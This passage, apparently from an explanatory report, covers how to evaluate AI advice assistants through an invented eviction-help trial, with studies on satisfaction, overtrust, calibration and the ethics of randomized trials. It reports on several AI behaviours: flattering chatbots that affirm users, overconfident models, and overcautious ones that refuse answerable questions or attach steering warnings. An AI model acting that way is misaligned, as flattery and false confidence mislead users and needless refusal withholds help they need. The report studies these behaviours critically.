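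In eight of the groups, the chatbot advised participants on their own problems, and a filter caught potentially harmful answers. These eight groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, called for concrete steps, or included the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

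By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on matters such as mood, anxiety and sleep, into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If the score has a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, then advice on a personal problem had at most a very small average advantage over a chat about a hobby.

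Both groups were back to roughly where they had started. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either group would have done without one.

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who talked about hobbies. Some of the control group surely had, because the chatbot made suggestions in those conversations too, and trying a new recipe is easy. Others may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it, or because they had done something they were going to do anyway. Only the gap of 16 points (plausibly 10 to 22) can be attributed to discussing a problem instead of a hobby, and even that gap might partly reflect a stronger wish to seem cooperative.

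People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. Both patterns also appeared in the hobby group, where the difference in well-being was if anything larger. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, or that some people tend to give favourable answers to every question. A provider with data only on its own users would lack this comparison and might publish both findings as evidence that its advice works.

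It is better to ask about behaviour without mentioning the advice. Researchers can ask people in both arms whether they have booked a doctor's appointment or applied for a job since a given date, and check their replies against records where these exist. In the invented city, the court's register already shows who filed an answer.

The trial also shows that one version of a chatbot can beat another without beating the control. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than those whose chatbot did not (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher, but still no higher than in the hobby group. The same could be true of Barr's two chatbots, since that study had no arm without a chatbot.

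The null result is limited because most participants had fairly minor problems and had one conversation with a model from May 2024, and three weeks is a short time for career advice to have an effect. The trial measured feelings and symptoms, so it does not show whether anyone repaired a friendship or found a better job. It is good evidence that a high rate of reported advice-following is a poor guide to well-being, but much weaker evidence that the advice was useless for the problems people brought.

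### Agreement pleases

People may also like an adviser because it takes their side. In an experiment from November 2026, Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. The winner's decision was binding. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

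Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave reasons. It also affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them also found it less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human.

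The model seems to have adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

None of this detectably changed how much people gave. Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The paper's title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a little stronger than the data allow. With about 140 people in each arm, the experiment cannot rule out that the AI lowered average donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1. Participants in the two advice arms had also named an amount before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The experiment shows that people can strongly prefer one adviser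 without acting very differently after hearing from it, but it cannot show whether anyone decided better, because there is no correct amount to give.

Advice that agrees with users might please them and still do harm. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), summarised in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), flattering AI advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. A user who is told they were right in a quarrel may leave satisfied but be slower to make peace. Maier and colleagues criticise another finding from that work, that AI flatters more than people do, because the human comparison came mostly from Reddit, a discussion site where users expect argument. In their own comparison, which used ordinary people as advisers, the AI still agreed far more often.

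In the UK trial, by contrast, the overall level of flattery and agreement in a conversation did not predict whether people followed the advice. Flattery alone did predict it, but that result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Ratings from long-standing users may also partly reflect familiarity with the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful and competent they found it, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did.

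### Hopes and hindsight

Satisfaction also depends on what people expected and on how things turned out. UCLA School of Law's *Evaluation of the Van Nuys Legal Self-Help Center* (2001) examined a walk-in centre, in a Los Angeles County courthouse, that helped people without lawyers fill in forms and understand procedure. Of the visitors who filled in a survey, 47% were extremely satisfied and 43% very satisfied. Yet tenants who had used the centre settled, went to trial and lost by default about as often as other tenants without lawyers.

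That comparison is weak evidence that the centre made no difference. It rests on about 50 cases in each group, without random assignment. Users paid lower rents than other tenants, and half of those interviewed said they would not have come to court without the centre. The share of sued tenants who filed an answer also rose from 42% to 49% after the centre opened. If the centre brought in people who would otherwise have lost by default, then matching other tenants' results was an improvement for them.

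The interviews outside the courtroom tell us more about satisfaction. UCLA School of Law asked 31 tenants and landlords, just after their hearings, whether they had been properly prepared.

| Felt properly prepared | Used the centre (14 people) | Did not use it (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the result | 83% | 100% |
| Not satisfied with the result | 25% | 29% |
| All | 50% | 71% |

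Users of the centre felt less prepared overall than non-users. According to the evaluation, the results explain this gap rather than the centre, because people who disliked their result rarely felt prepared, whether or not they had used the centre. Judging from the percentages, 6 of the 14 users were satisfied with their result, compared with 10 of the 17 non-users. This difference in satisfaction accounts for about half of the gap in preparedness, and with so few people the rest could easily be chance.

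Losing may have made people decide in hindsight that they had been unprepared, or they may really have been unprepared and lost for that reason. An interview after the hearing cannot show which explanation is right.

Help can also raise people's hopes and leave them disappointed. One judge in Van Nuys complained that the centre led tenants to believe they could win hopeless cases, so they spent time in court when they should have been looking for somewhere to live. The evaluators thought the judges might be failing to apply law that favoured the tenants. McCord explained the harm to the Cambridge-Somerville boys similarly, arguing that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil them. That remains a conjecture, and Northeastern University treats another of McCord's explanations, the influence of other troubled boys, as perhaps the most important.

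Raised hopes can also lower users' ratings of good help. A tenant who expected to be evicted may be delighted with six more weeks in the home, but one whom an assistant encouraged to expect victory may resent the same result. Satisfaction scores can therefore be too low as well as too high. The Sichuan hospital trial also suggests this, since patients changed their treatment after using a chatbot but were no more satisfied with their visits.

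### Those who did badly may not answer

Suppose that 60 of 100 users of the invented assistant keep their homes and 40 lose them. If 90% of those who keep their homes and 40% of those who lose them are satisfied with the assistant, then 70% of all users are satisfied. But those who lose their homes have moved and changed their phone numbers, so they are harder to reach. If only 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 60% of those who keep their homes, the city will report that 81% of users are satisfied.

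Some surveys leave out the people with the worst results. The interviews in Van Nuys missed every tenant who had lost their case by not coming to court. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, the survey of whether the programme had helped participants left out the men who had died young.

Barr received survey answers after 460 of the 866 conversations. The missing answers alone probably don't explain why more users of the structured chatbot than of the minimal one felt prepared. If people who skipped the survey after using the minimal version felt as prepared as those who answered, the gap would close only if about 38% of those who skipped it after using the structured version felt prepared, compared with 74% of those who answered. The exclusions made before this stage are more worrying, because the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Of the people who opened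 the chatbot, the analysis kept 50% of those with the structured version but 42% of those with the minimal one, mainly because it dropped conversations that were empty or not about health.

### When satisfaction is a benefit in itself

Satisfaction still has some value. Being evicted is frightening, and an assistant that lets a tenant sleep during the three weeks before a hearing has done some good even if the judge's order is the same. Greiner and Pattanayak acknowledge that the records in their trial covered only the workers' financial interests. The Harvard students may have made their clients feel taken seriously, which the trial would not have measured.

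Researchers on procedural justice study whether people feel that an authority listened to them and treated them fairly, whatever it decided. NYC Department of Social Services (2020) based its definition of quality mainly on that idea when it evaluated the free lawyers that New York City provides to tenants facing eviction. Losing a case may also affect people's sense of fairness less than it affects their other judgements. In Van Nuys, 78% of the people interviewed thought the proceedings had been fair, and most thought so regardless of the result. But people who had not used the centre thought so too, so the finding can't be attributed to the centre.

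The claim that an assistant provides comfort or dignity has to be tested like any other claimed benefit, by comparing people who were offered the assistant with people who were not. Even real comfort may do harm, because a reassured tenant may stop calling the legal-aid office or put off looking for another home. Whether the comfort is worth that risk depends on how often this happens, which a trial can measure by recording calls to the office and housing searches in both arms.

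### Asking the same people before and after the result

The invented city can measure satisfaction and benefit separately by interviewing a random sample of tenants from the first two arms, which receive the letter alone or the letter and the assistant. An interviewer calls each sampled tenant twice, first just after the deadline for answering the court, when most cases are still undecided, and again a few weeks after the case ends. The city takes each case's result from court records, for every tenant in the trial.

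The questions have to make sense in both arms. Tenants without the assistant cannot rate it, so the interviewer asks everyone how satisfied they are with the help they have had from any source, how prepared and how worried they feel, and whether they expect to keep their home. In the second call, the interviewer repeats the questions about help and preparation and asks how fairly the court treated the tenants. The interviewer asks about the assistant last, and only in the arm that has it, to help improve it.

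Suppose the answers look like this, and that after the result, in both arms, 80% of tenants who kept their homes are satisfied with the help they had, compared with 30% of those who lost their homes.

| Invented result | Letter only | Letter and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the help, before the result | 50% | 70% |
| Kept their home | 55% | 55% |
| Satisfied with the help, after the result | 57.5% | 57.5% |

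With both interviews and the court's records, the city can see that the assistant made the wait easier but did not change who kept their home, and can decide whether an easier wait is worth the price. If it had interviewed tenants only before the result, it would have seen a gain of 20 points and might have thought that the assistant works. Interviews held only afterwards would have led it to conclude that tenants got nothing from the assistant.

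The city should not compare only the tenants who lost, to see whether those with the assistant took the loss better. If the assistant helps tenants with easier cases win, those who still lose will have had harder cases than the tenants who lost in the other arm.

Satisfied users might keep their homes more often than dissatisfied ones simply because they had stronger cases, so comparing the two groups would not show whether satisfaction is a good proxy for benefit. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign users to several versions of the assistant and check whether people keep their homes more often with the versions that satisfy users more.

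The first call could change how tenants answer the second, because people like to be consistent. The city can test for this by making the first call to only a randomly chosen half of the sample and the second call to everyone. If the two halves answer the second call alike, the first call had little effect. For each arm, the city should also publish how many tenants answered, separately for those who kept their homes and those who lost them. Court records show the result for tenants who did not answer, so readers can see whether tenants who lost their homes were less likely to answer.

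## Measuring the harm done by overconfident advice

A tenant can be pleased with advice that makes their situation worse. For example, an AI assistant might write "You have ten days to answer the court" when the court allows five. Researchers should measure three things separately.

- **The advice is wrong.** A lawyer can establish this by comparing the reply with the court's rules.
- **The assistant sounds surer than it should.** "I think it is ten days, but check with the clerk" contains the same error, but gives the tenant a reason to phone the courthouse.
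- **The tenant becomes surer than before.** Someone who had planned to ask a neighbour about the deadline may no longer see the need.

Correct advice can also do harm. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* discusses people whose partners stalk or abuse them, for whom a technically sound change to a phone or an account can alert the abuser or destroy evidence. It therefore calls for evaluators to ask what happens if the user follows the advice, as well as whether the advice is true.

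### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated adviser is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. An overconfident adviser who is equally sure gets fewer right.

The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose the assistant gives one right answer and one wrong one:

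- 90% sure of both: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is 0.41.
- 50% sure of both: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so the score is 0.25.

In the second line the assistant is perfectly calibrated, but the tenant can't tell which answer to check. If it were 90% sure of the right answer and 10% sure of the wrong one, it would score 0.01.

Language models tend to be overconfident when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number. In one test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers. Only one could be right, so the four ratings should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the researchers presented the answers as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they presented them as the user's.

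In ordinary use, a chatbot often gives no sign of how confident it is, which can mislead users (UC Irvine, 2025). To measure how sure an assistant sounds, researchers may therefore have to ask readers to rate its wording.

### Four cases of reliance

| | The tenant follows the advice | The tenant does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Gains, if they would have decided wrongly alone | Misses a possible gain (under-reliance) |
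| Advice is wrong | Is harmed, if they would have decided rightly alone (over-reliance) | Avoids the harm |

A more persuasive assistant gets people to follow more of its advice, whether right or wrong, so a rise in trust is neither good nor bad in itself. The aim is for people to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, which they often fail to do. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes an experiment in which people took too little account of what their advisers were like, and advice improved their performance less than it could have.

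Researchers need to know what each person would have done without the advice to sort people into the four cases. If a tenant already planned to file on Friday and the assistant tells her to file on Friday, she has not relied on the advice. Researchers can ask for an answer before and after the advice in the laboratory, but they need a control arm in the field.

### How an average gain hides harm

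Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and half of them would have made the right decision without it. The assistant gives right advice to 800 people and wrong advice to the other 200.

| Advice received | Users | Right decisions without it | Right decisions with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 400 (50%) | 560 (70%) | +160 |
| Wrong | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20 (10%) | −80 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 580 (58%) | +80 |

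A randomized trial would accurately measure a gain of 8 percentage points, but it would not show that 80 people made a wrong decision because of the assistant. If losing a right decision does twice as much harm as gaining one does good, the harm to those 80 people cancels the benefit to the 160 who gained a right decision (160 − 2 × 80 = 0).

It also matters who the 200 are. If most of them live in subsidised housing, where different eviction rules apply, the city could switch the assistant off for those tenants and keep most of the gain.

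To measure the effects of right and wrong advice separately, the city has to know which tenants in the control arm would have received wrong advice. It can estimate this by running the same version of the assistant on the court papers of tenants in both arms and having lawyers grade the replies. It then compares the arms separately for cases with right replies and cases with wrong ones. This works only to the extent that replies based on the papers resemble what the assistant would write in a real conversation.

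### When the AI is almost always wrong

Following an AI's advice is often sensible, so researchers studying the effect of bad advice need questions that the AI gets wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used visual details from films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Little online text mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were asked six of these questions and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers randomly chose who had access to the AI's answers.

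In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it. In the others, when accuracy earned no money, people declined between 17% and 36% of the time without the AI and between 1% and 6% with it. In the three experiments that also measured accuracy, again without payment, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. So besides supplying answers people lacked, the AI must have led some of them to give up answers they would have got right.

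One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of answers that were right. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9, but 10% of answers were right. If every participant had stated the average confidence, the Brier score would have been about 0.20 without the AI and 0.52 with it. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

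In another experiment, financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with the AI, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Those with the incentives also consulted the AI less often.

These experiments show what happens when advice is wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens. Some newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and someone who had found chatbots reliable could reasonably have accepted the answers. The effect could still harm tenants, since people often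 phone a lawyer because they don't know the answer.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied whether laypeople notice when medical advice is inaccurate. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, which the researchers sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In one of three experiments, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

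| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

In another of the experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5.

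The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks. The physicians who graded the AI's answers knew that an AI had written them. When other physicians graded the answers without knowing the source, the AI's answers and the doctors' did not differ significantly in accuracy. The low grades may therefore partly reflect prejudice against AI, and the doctors' answers may not have been a high standard.

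Laypeople trusted the inaccurate AI answers almost as much as the accurate ones, which is more informative. But they were only imagining themselves as patients, and the answers came from GPT-3, which is far behind current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be no easier for laypeople to spot.

### Whether warnings and stated uncertainty help

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing an AI's uncertainty helps people avoid its mistakes. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could check the answers through links or a web search. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty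 was highest.

When the AI's answers showed no sign of uncertainty, people accepted about 82% of the right ones and about half of the wrong ones. None of the three uncertainty displays made participants significantly more accurate, though scores for the whole answer or for each step lowered their confidence in their own answers. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67%), and scores for each step made them less likely to check elsewhere. The displays might have worked better with more accurate uncertainty scores, because the model produced its own and often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

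*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes two earlier studies with similar results. In one, confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. In the other, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. For the invented assistant, a link to the court's own page on deadlines may therefore be more useful than a confidence percentage.

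General warnings have a mixed record. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two image-classification experiments in which telling people to be sceptical of an AI did not help and tended to worsen their performance. *PaperTrail* (2026), by contrast, cites a study in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the measure is hard to trust.

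### When the AI declines to advise

An assistant can also decline to answer when it is unsure, but users dislike this. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but had no significant effect when they were common. A developer who relies on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward an assistant for guessing.

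Declining to advise can also change how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*) analysed data from an experiment in which 455 people each made eight financial decisions with an AI's help. In one arm, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions, and participants were told beforehand that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

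| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert in finance | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| All others | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice, since their acceptance fell when the AI always advised and held up when it sometimes declined. The fall in acceptance among people who did not rate themselves as experts could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. Most tenants facing their first eviction case probably resemble the people who did not rate themselves as experts.

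All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the AI withheld it at random, so the results do not show whether declining to give advice prevents harm. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, partly for misunderstanding the instructions, which differed between the arms.

Too much caution also does harm, because people lose advice that would have helped them. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented facts when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. An overcautious chatbot can also steer people without refusing to answer, as the hospital chatbot in Sichuan did by attaching warnings to most of its mentions of antibiotics.

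The city can compare the two risks in the example of 1,000 users. Suppose a cautious version of the assistant withholds 150 of the 200 wrong replies, but also 400 of the 800 right ones. If users who get no reply decide as well as they would have unaided, the cautious version adds 80 right decisions and loses 20. The net gain falls from 80 to 60, but the advice harms only a quarter as many people. The cautious version is better if losing a right decision matters more than about 1.3 times as much as gaining one. The panel of former tenants that ranked the outcomes could also set that weight.

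### What to record in the field

In the invented city, researchers can look for harm in six places. They should measure each the same way in every arm, because tenants without the assistant also make mistakes and may get bad advice from a general chatbot.

| Possible harm | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Ask a random sample how sure they are of their deadline and of keeping their home, then compare with the facts | The question may change what people do |
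| Missed deadline | Court records | Some tenants have already moved out |
| Hopeless claim pursued | Lawyers grade a random sample of cases | Lawyers may recognise the assistant's style |
| Good settlement refused | Mediators record offers, and lawyers grade them before the case ends | Any refusal looks foolish after a loss |
| Professional help forgone | The legal-aid office's call records, matched by case number | Some callers did not need a lawyer |
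| Court penalty for citing an invented case | Check the citations in tenants' filings, and count penalties | Judges do not notice every invented case |

The city can ask tenants how confident they are before the letters go out and again after the deadline. The later answers are enough for a fair comparison between the arms, and the earlier ones show whose confidence changed. The most worrying group is tenants who were unsure before and are now sure of the wrong date. Asking about confidence may itself affect behaviour. In the experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence, people without the AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, and the researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing. The city can check for this by leaving the question out for part of each arm, as with the satisfaction interviews.

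Researchers should also ask tenants whether they checked the deadline with anyone else. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, checking and reliance as separate outcomes, and a tenant may well doubt a reply but follow it without checking.

The city should count hopeless answers per 100 tenants in each arm of the trial, not per 100 answers filed. If the assistant persuades more people to file, the number of hopeless answers could rise while their share stays the same. To keep the lawyers from knowing which arm a case came from, someone can give them a plain list of the facts and defences instead of the tenant's own text.

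A tenant who turns down a settlement offering six more weeks in the home and a cancelled debt may have had good reason to expect better, so lawyers should judge the offer on what the tenant could have known that day. A fall in calls to legal aid is good if the assistant answered simple questions, and bad if tenants with strong but complicated defences stopped calling. A lawyer can identify those defences from the court papers, without knowing which trial arm each tenant was in, and the city can then compare how often those tenants called in each arm.

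### Harms too rare for a trial to count

Suppose the assistant causes one user in 1,000 to lose a home they would have kept. The trial with 1,560 tenants per arm would have about 780 users if half of the tenants with a code opened the assistant, and there is a 46% chance that none of them would suffer this harm. Even if the city somehow knew that none had, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 260. (A common rule for the upper limit, when nothing has happened, is three divided by the number of people.)

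Counting events in both arms takes far more people, and few cities could run such a trial alone. If court penalties for invented citations affect 0.1% of tenants without the assistant and using it raises this to 0.3%, the city needs roughly 7,800 tenants per arm when everyone offered the assistant uses it. If only half use it, the city needs about 23,500 per arm.

Reviewing individual cases can reveal some of these harms much sooner. The city asks a lawyer to examine every case where a tenant used the assistant and then missed the deadline or received a court penalty. If the lawyer finds in the log that the assistant gave the wrong date, and the tenant filed on that date, the advice very probably caused the harm. One such case is enough to justify a correction. Reviewers should also examine the same kinds of cases in the control arm, including any chatbot conversations those tenants are willing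 to share. Otherwise they may blame the assistant for mistakes that are just as common without it.

Lawyers should also read a random sample of conversations, whatever the outcome, because dangerous replies are more common than the disasters they cause. If one conversation in 100 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Only a comparison between the arms can detect harm that leaves no trace in the log, such as when a tenant reads a correct reply, feels reassured and never calls a lawyer.

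## When it is right to withhold help by lot

The main comparison in the invented city leaves half of its tenants without the assistant. If the assistant works, some of them will lose homes that it could have saved. In the Philadelphia divorce trial, people who lost the draw also missed a large benefit. The researchers defended the draw by saying there were far too few volunteer lawyers. According to Harvard Law School, only 15% of eligible people received an offer during the study.

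The case for such a lottery has four premises:

1. There is too little help for everyone who qualifies.
2. Some people will therefore go without it, whether or not anyone runs a trial.
3. Nobody knows whether the help works.
4. Among people with equal claims, a lottery is a fair way to choose.

Fernandez Lynch, Greiner and Cohen (2020), in *Overcoming Obstacles to Experiments in Legal Practice*, criticise judges, lawyers and legal-aid providers for rarely testing what they do and for being particularly averse to randomized trials. In a Harvard Law School article about the paper, also titled *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*, Greiner treats scarcity and uncertainty as separate justifications for withholding help by lot. If nobody knows whether a risk score leads to better bail decisions, using it for some defendants and not for others does no foreseeable harm. One group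 may turn out worse off, but nobody could have known which. If help clearly works but is scarce, a lottery can still be fair. Critics had compared this to randomizing parachutes on a falling plane. Greiner answers that sometimes there aren't enough parachutes, and that a person handing them out might choose badly.

The fourth premise fails when some people have a stronger claim to help than others. Greiner (2019) notes that in some places most low-income survivors of domestic violence who ask a court for a protection order will not get full representation. A survivor in immediate danger has a stronger claim to that help than one whose abuser has moved abroad. A provider should serve those in the most danger first and hold a lottery only among the rest.

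### When the help is not scarce

A lawyer who spends an hour on one tenant cannot spend it on another. But an AI assistant can serve one more tenant for a few cents, so withholding it from one person does not free it for someone else. The Sichuan hospital could presumably have sent its chatbot link to every patient. Its lottery was defensible because nobody knew whether the chatbot would help patients. Even afterwards, the researchers could not tell whether it had.

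Some parts of an AI service are still scarce, such as the paralegals who phone tenants and the lawyers who check replies in a second language. In the invented city's four-arm trial, the shortage of paralegals therefore justifies allocating their calls by lot. The city can justify withholding the assistant only if it is uncertain whether the assistant helps, and issuing too few access codes doesn't change that.

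Withholding one AI assistant also takes less from tenants than withholding a lawyer, because they can ask a general chatbot the same questions. But the city still needs a reason to impose even this smaller possible loss.

### What counts as not knowing

That reason is equipoise, real uncertainty among informed people about which arm is better for participants. In medicine, the usual standard is honest disagreement among experts, so a doctor who favours one arm may still enrol patients. Many ethicists base this rule on a doctor's duty to each patient, which city officials and social scientists don't have.

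*The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) bases a similar rule on what governments owe their residents. For important goods such as housing, education and health, a government owes people the most effective proven policy that respects their rights and that it could afford if it raised and spent money justly. The government may run a trial only if, for every arm, experts either know that the arm is better than this policy or reasonably disagree about whether it is worse.

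MacKay applied the rule to a trial of Homebase, a New York City programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, benefits and legal referrals. In 2010 the city randomly gave the programme's services to 208 households and refused them to 207. Critics objected that the city was denying people help that worked. The programme served about 5,500 households a year and turned away about 1,500, and the trial did not increase the number turned away.

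MacKay does not think this shortage is enough to justify the trial, because the city might have had a duty to fund the programme fully. If the city had that duty, and if experts could not reasonably doubt that the programme worked, the trial wronged the households that were refused help. MacKay leaves both questions open. Part of the evidence that the programme worked was that over 90% of the households it served stayed out of shelters for a year. That figure could not have removed the doubt, because there was no comparison group and many of those households might have stayed out anyway.

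A legal-aid office that runs a trial can't raise its own budget, so it can honestly give scarcity as its reason for withholding help by lot. If a city government runs the trial and sets the budget, it has to explain why the help is scarce.

*Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay, 2020) allows some lotteries without equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better. A government may test a policy that it knows to be better but has no duty to provide, for example because it may not be able to afford it. Ontario tested a guaranteed income on this basis. A government may also use a lottery while it introduces a policy that it cannot yet give to everyone. In both cases, the people in the draw must have equally strong claims. When a policy is being introduced gradually, nobody may wait longer than real limits on money or staff require.

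These exceptions rarely apply to AI, because giving software to more people costs little. Once there is convincing evidence that the assistant helps tenants keep their homes, the city probably owes it to every tenant, and withholding it becomes hard to defend. A shortage of lawyers, by contrast, could justify a lottery for years after there was convincing evidence that they help.

A paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, subtitled *An argument from Clinical Equipoise*, argues that the medical concept of equipoise can have no equivalent in policy. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, also sees difficulties in borrowing the concept but argues that MacKay's version avoids them. Whether or not the standard is called equipoise, a city that gives one group less than another needs to show that it did not already know which group would do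 better.

An early test does not always end the uncertainty. 3ie's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* discusses help that worked in a pilot or small trial but may not work in ordinary conditions. If the invented assistant passed its vignette study, nobody would doubt that it helps people state the right deadline, but experts could still disagree about whether it saves homes. That disagreement would be reasonable because field trials so far have had mixed results, including losses among weaker businesses in Kenya.

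Researchers who want to run a trial have a motive to conclude that it is still unclear whether the assistant helps. The city could check this by asking legal-aid lawyers, judges and former tenants to write down, separately, what results they expect in each arm of the trial. If nearly all of them expect the assistant to save homes and do little harm, and they have good evidence for it, the city should choose a design that lets everyone use the assistant.

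### The objections of legal-aid providers

When Greiner and Pattanayak asked legal-aid offices to take part in trials, one objection was that randomizing is "heartless". They asked what this meant and found that the trial made providers notice people they had been turning away all along, often at the first phone call. One provider said, "We can see the blood now." This answers the objection where help is scarce, because those people would have been refused anyway. It does not answer it for an assistant that the city could give to everyone, because the trial itself would cause the refusals.

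When lawyers say they can tell who needs help, Greiner and Pattanayak reply that double randomization can test the claim. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the skill as established, but it doesn't show that lawyers lack it.

Another objection was that a lottery may pass over a tenant with three children in favour of a tenant with none. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that this assumes the provider's help makes tenants more likely to keep their homes, which they consider poorly understood and in need of testing. This reply is weaker, because if the help might work, it makes sense to offer it first to the people with most to lose, unless it is about as likely to do harm. A better answer is that a lottery can take need into account. A provider can serve the neediest families before the draw, or give them a 75% chance of help and everyone else 50%, and weight the results as the Harvard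 trial did.

Providers also feared that opponents of legal aid would use a bad result to cut their funding. The lawyer Richard Zorza, whom Greiner and Pattanayak quote, conceded that this might happen but saw it as a reason for more and better research. He is right about research in general, but that does little for an office whose small trial finds no effect. Such an office can protect itself by making the trial large enough and publishing beforehand what a null result would and would not mean. With AI, a good result also carries a risk, because a city could use it to cut the budget for lawyers even if the trial only compared the assistant with a letter and so gave no support for the cut.

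### Why people dislike experiments

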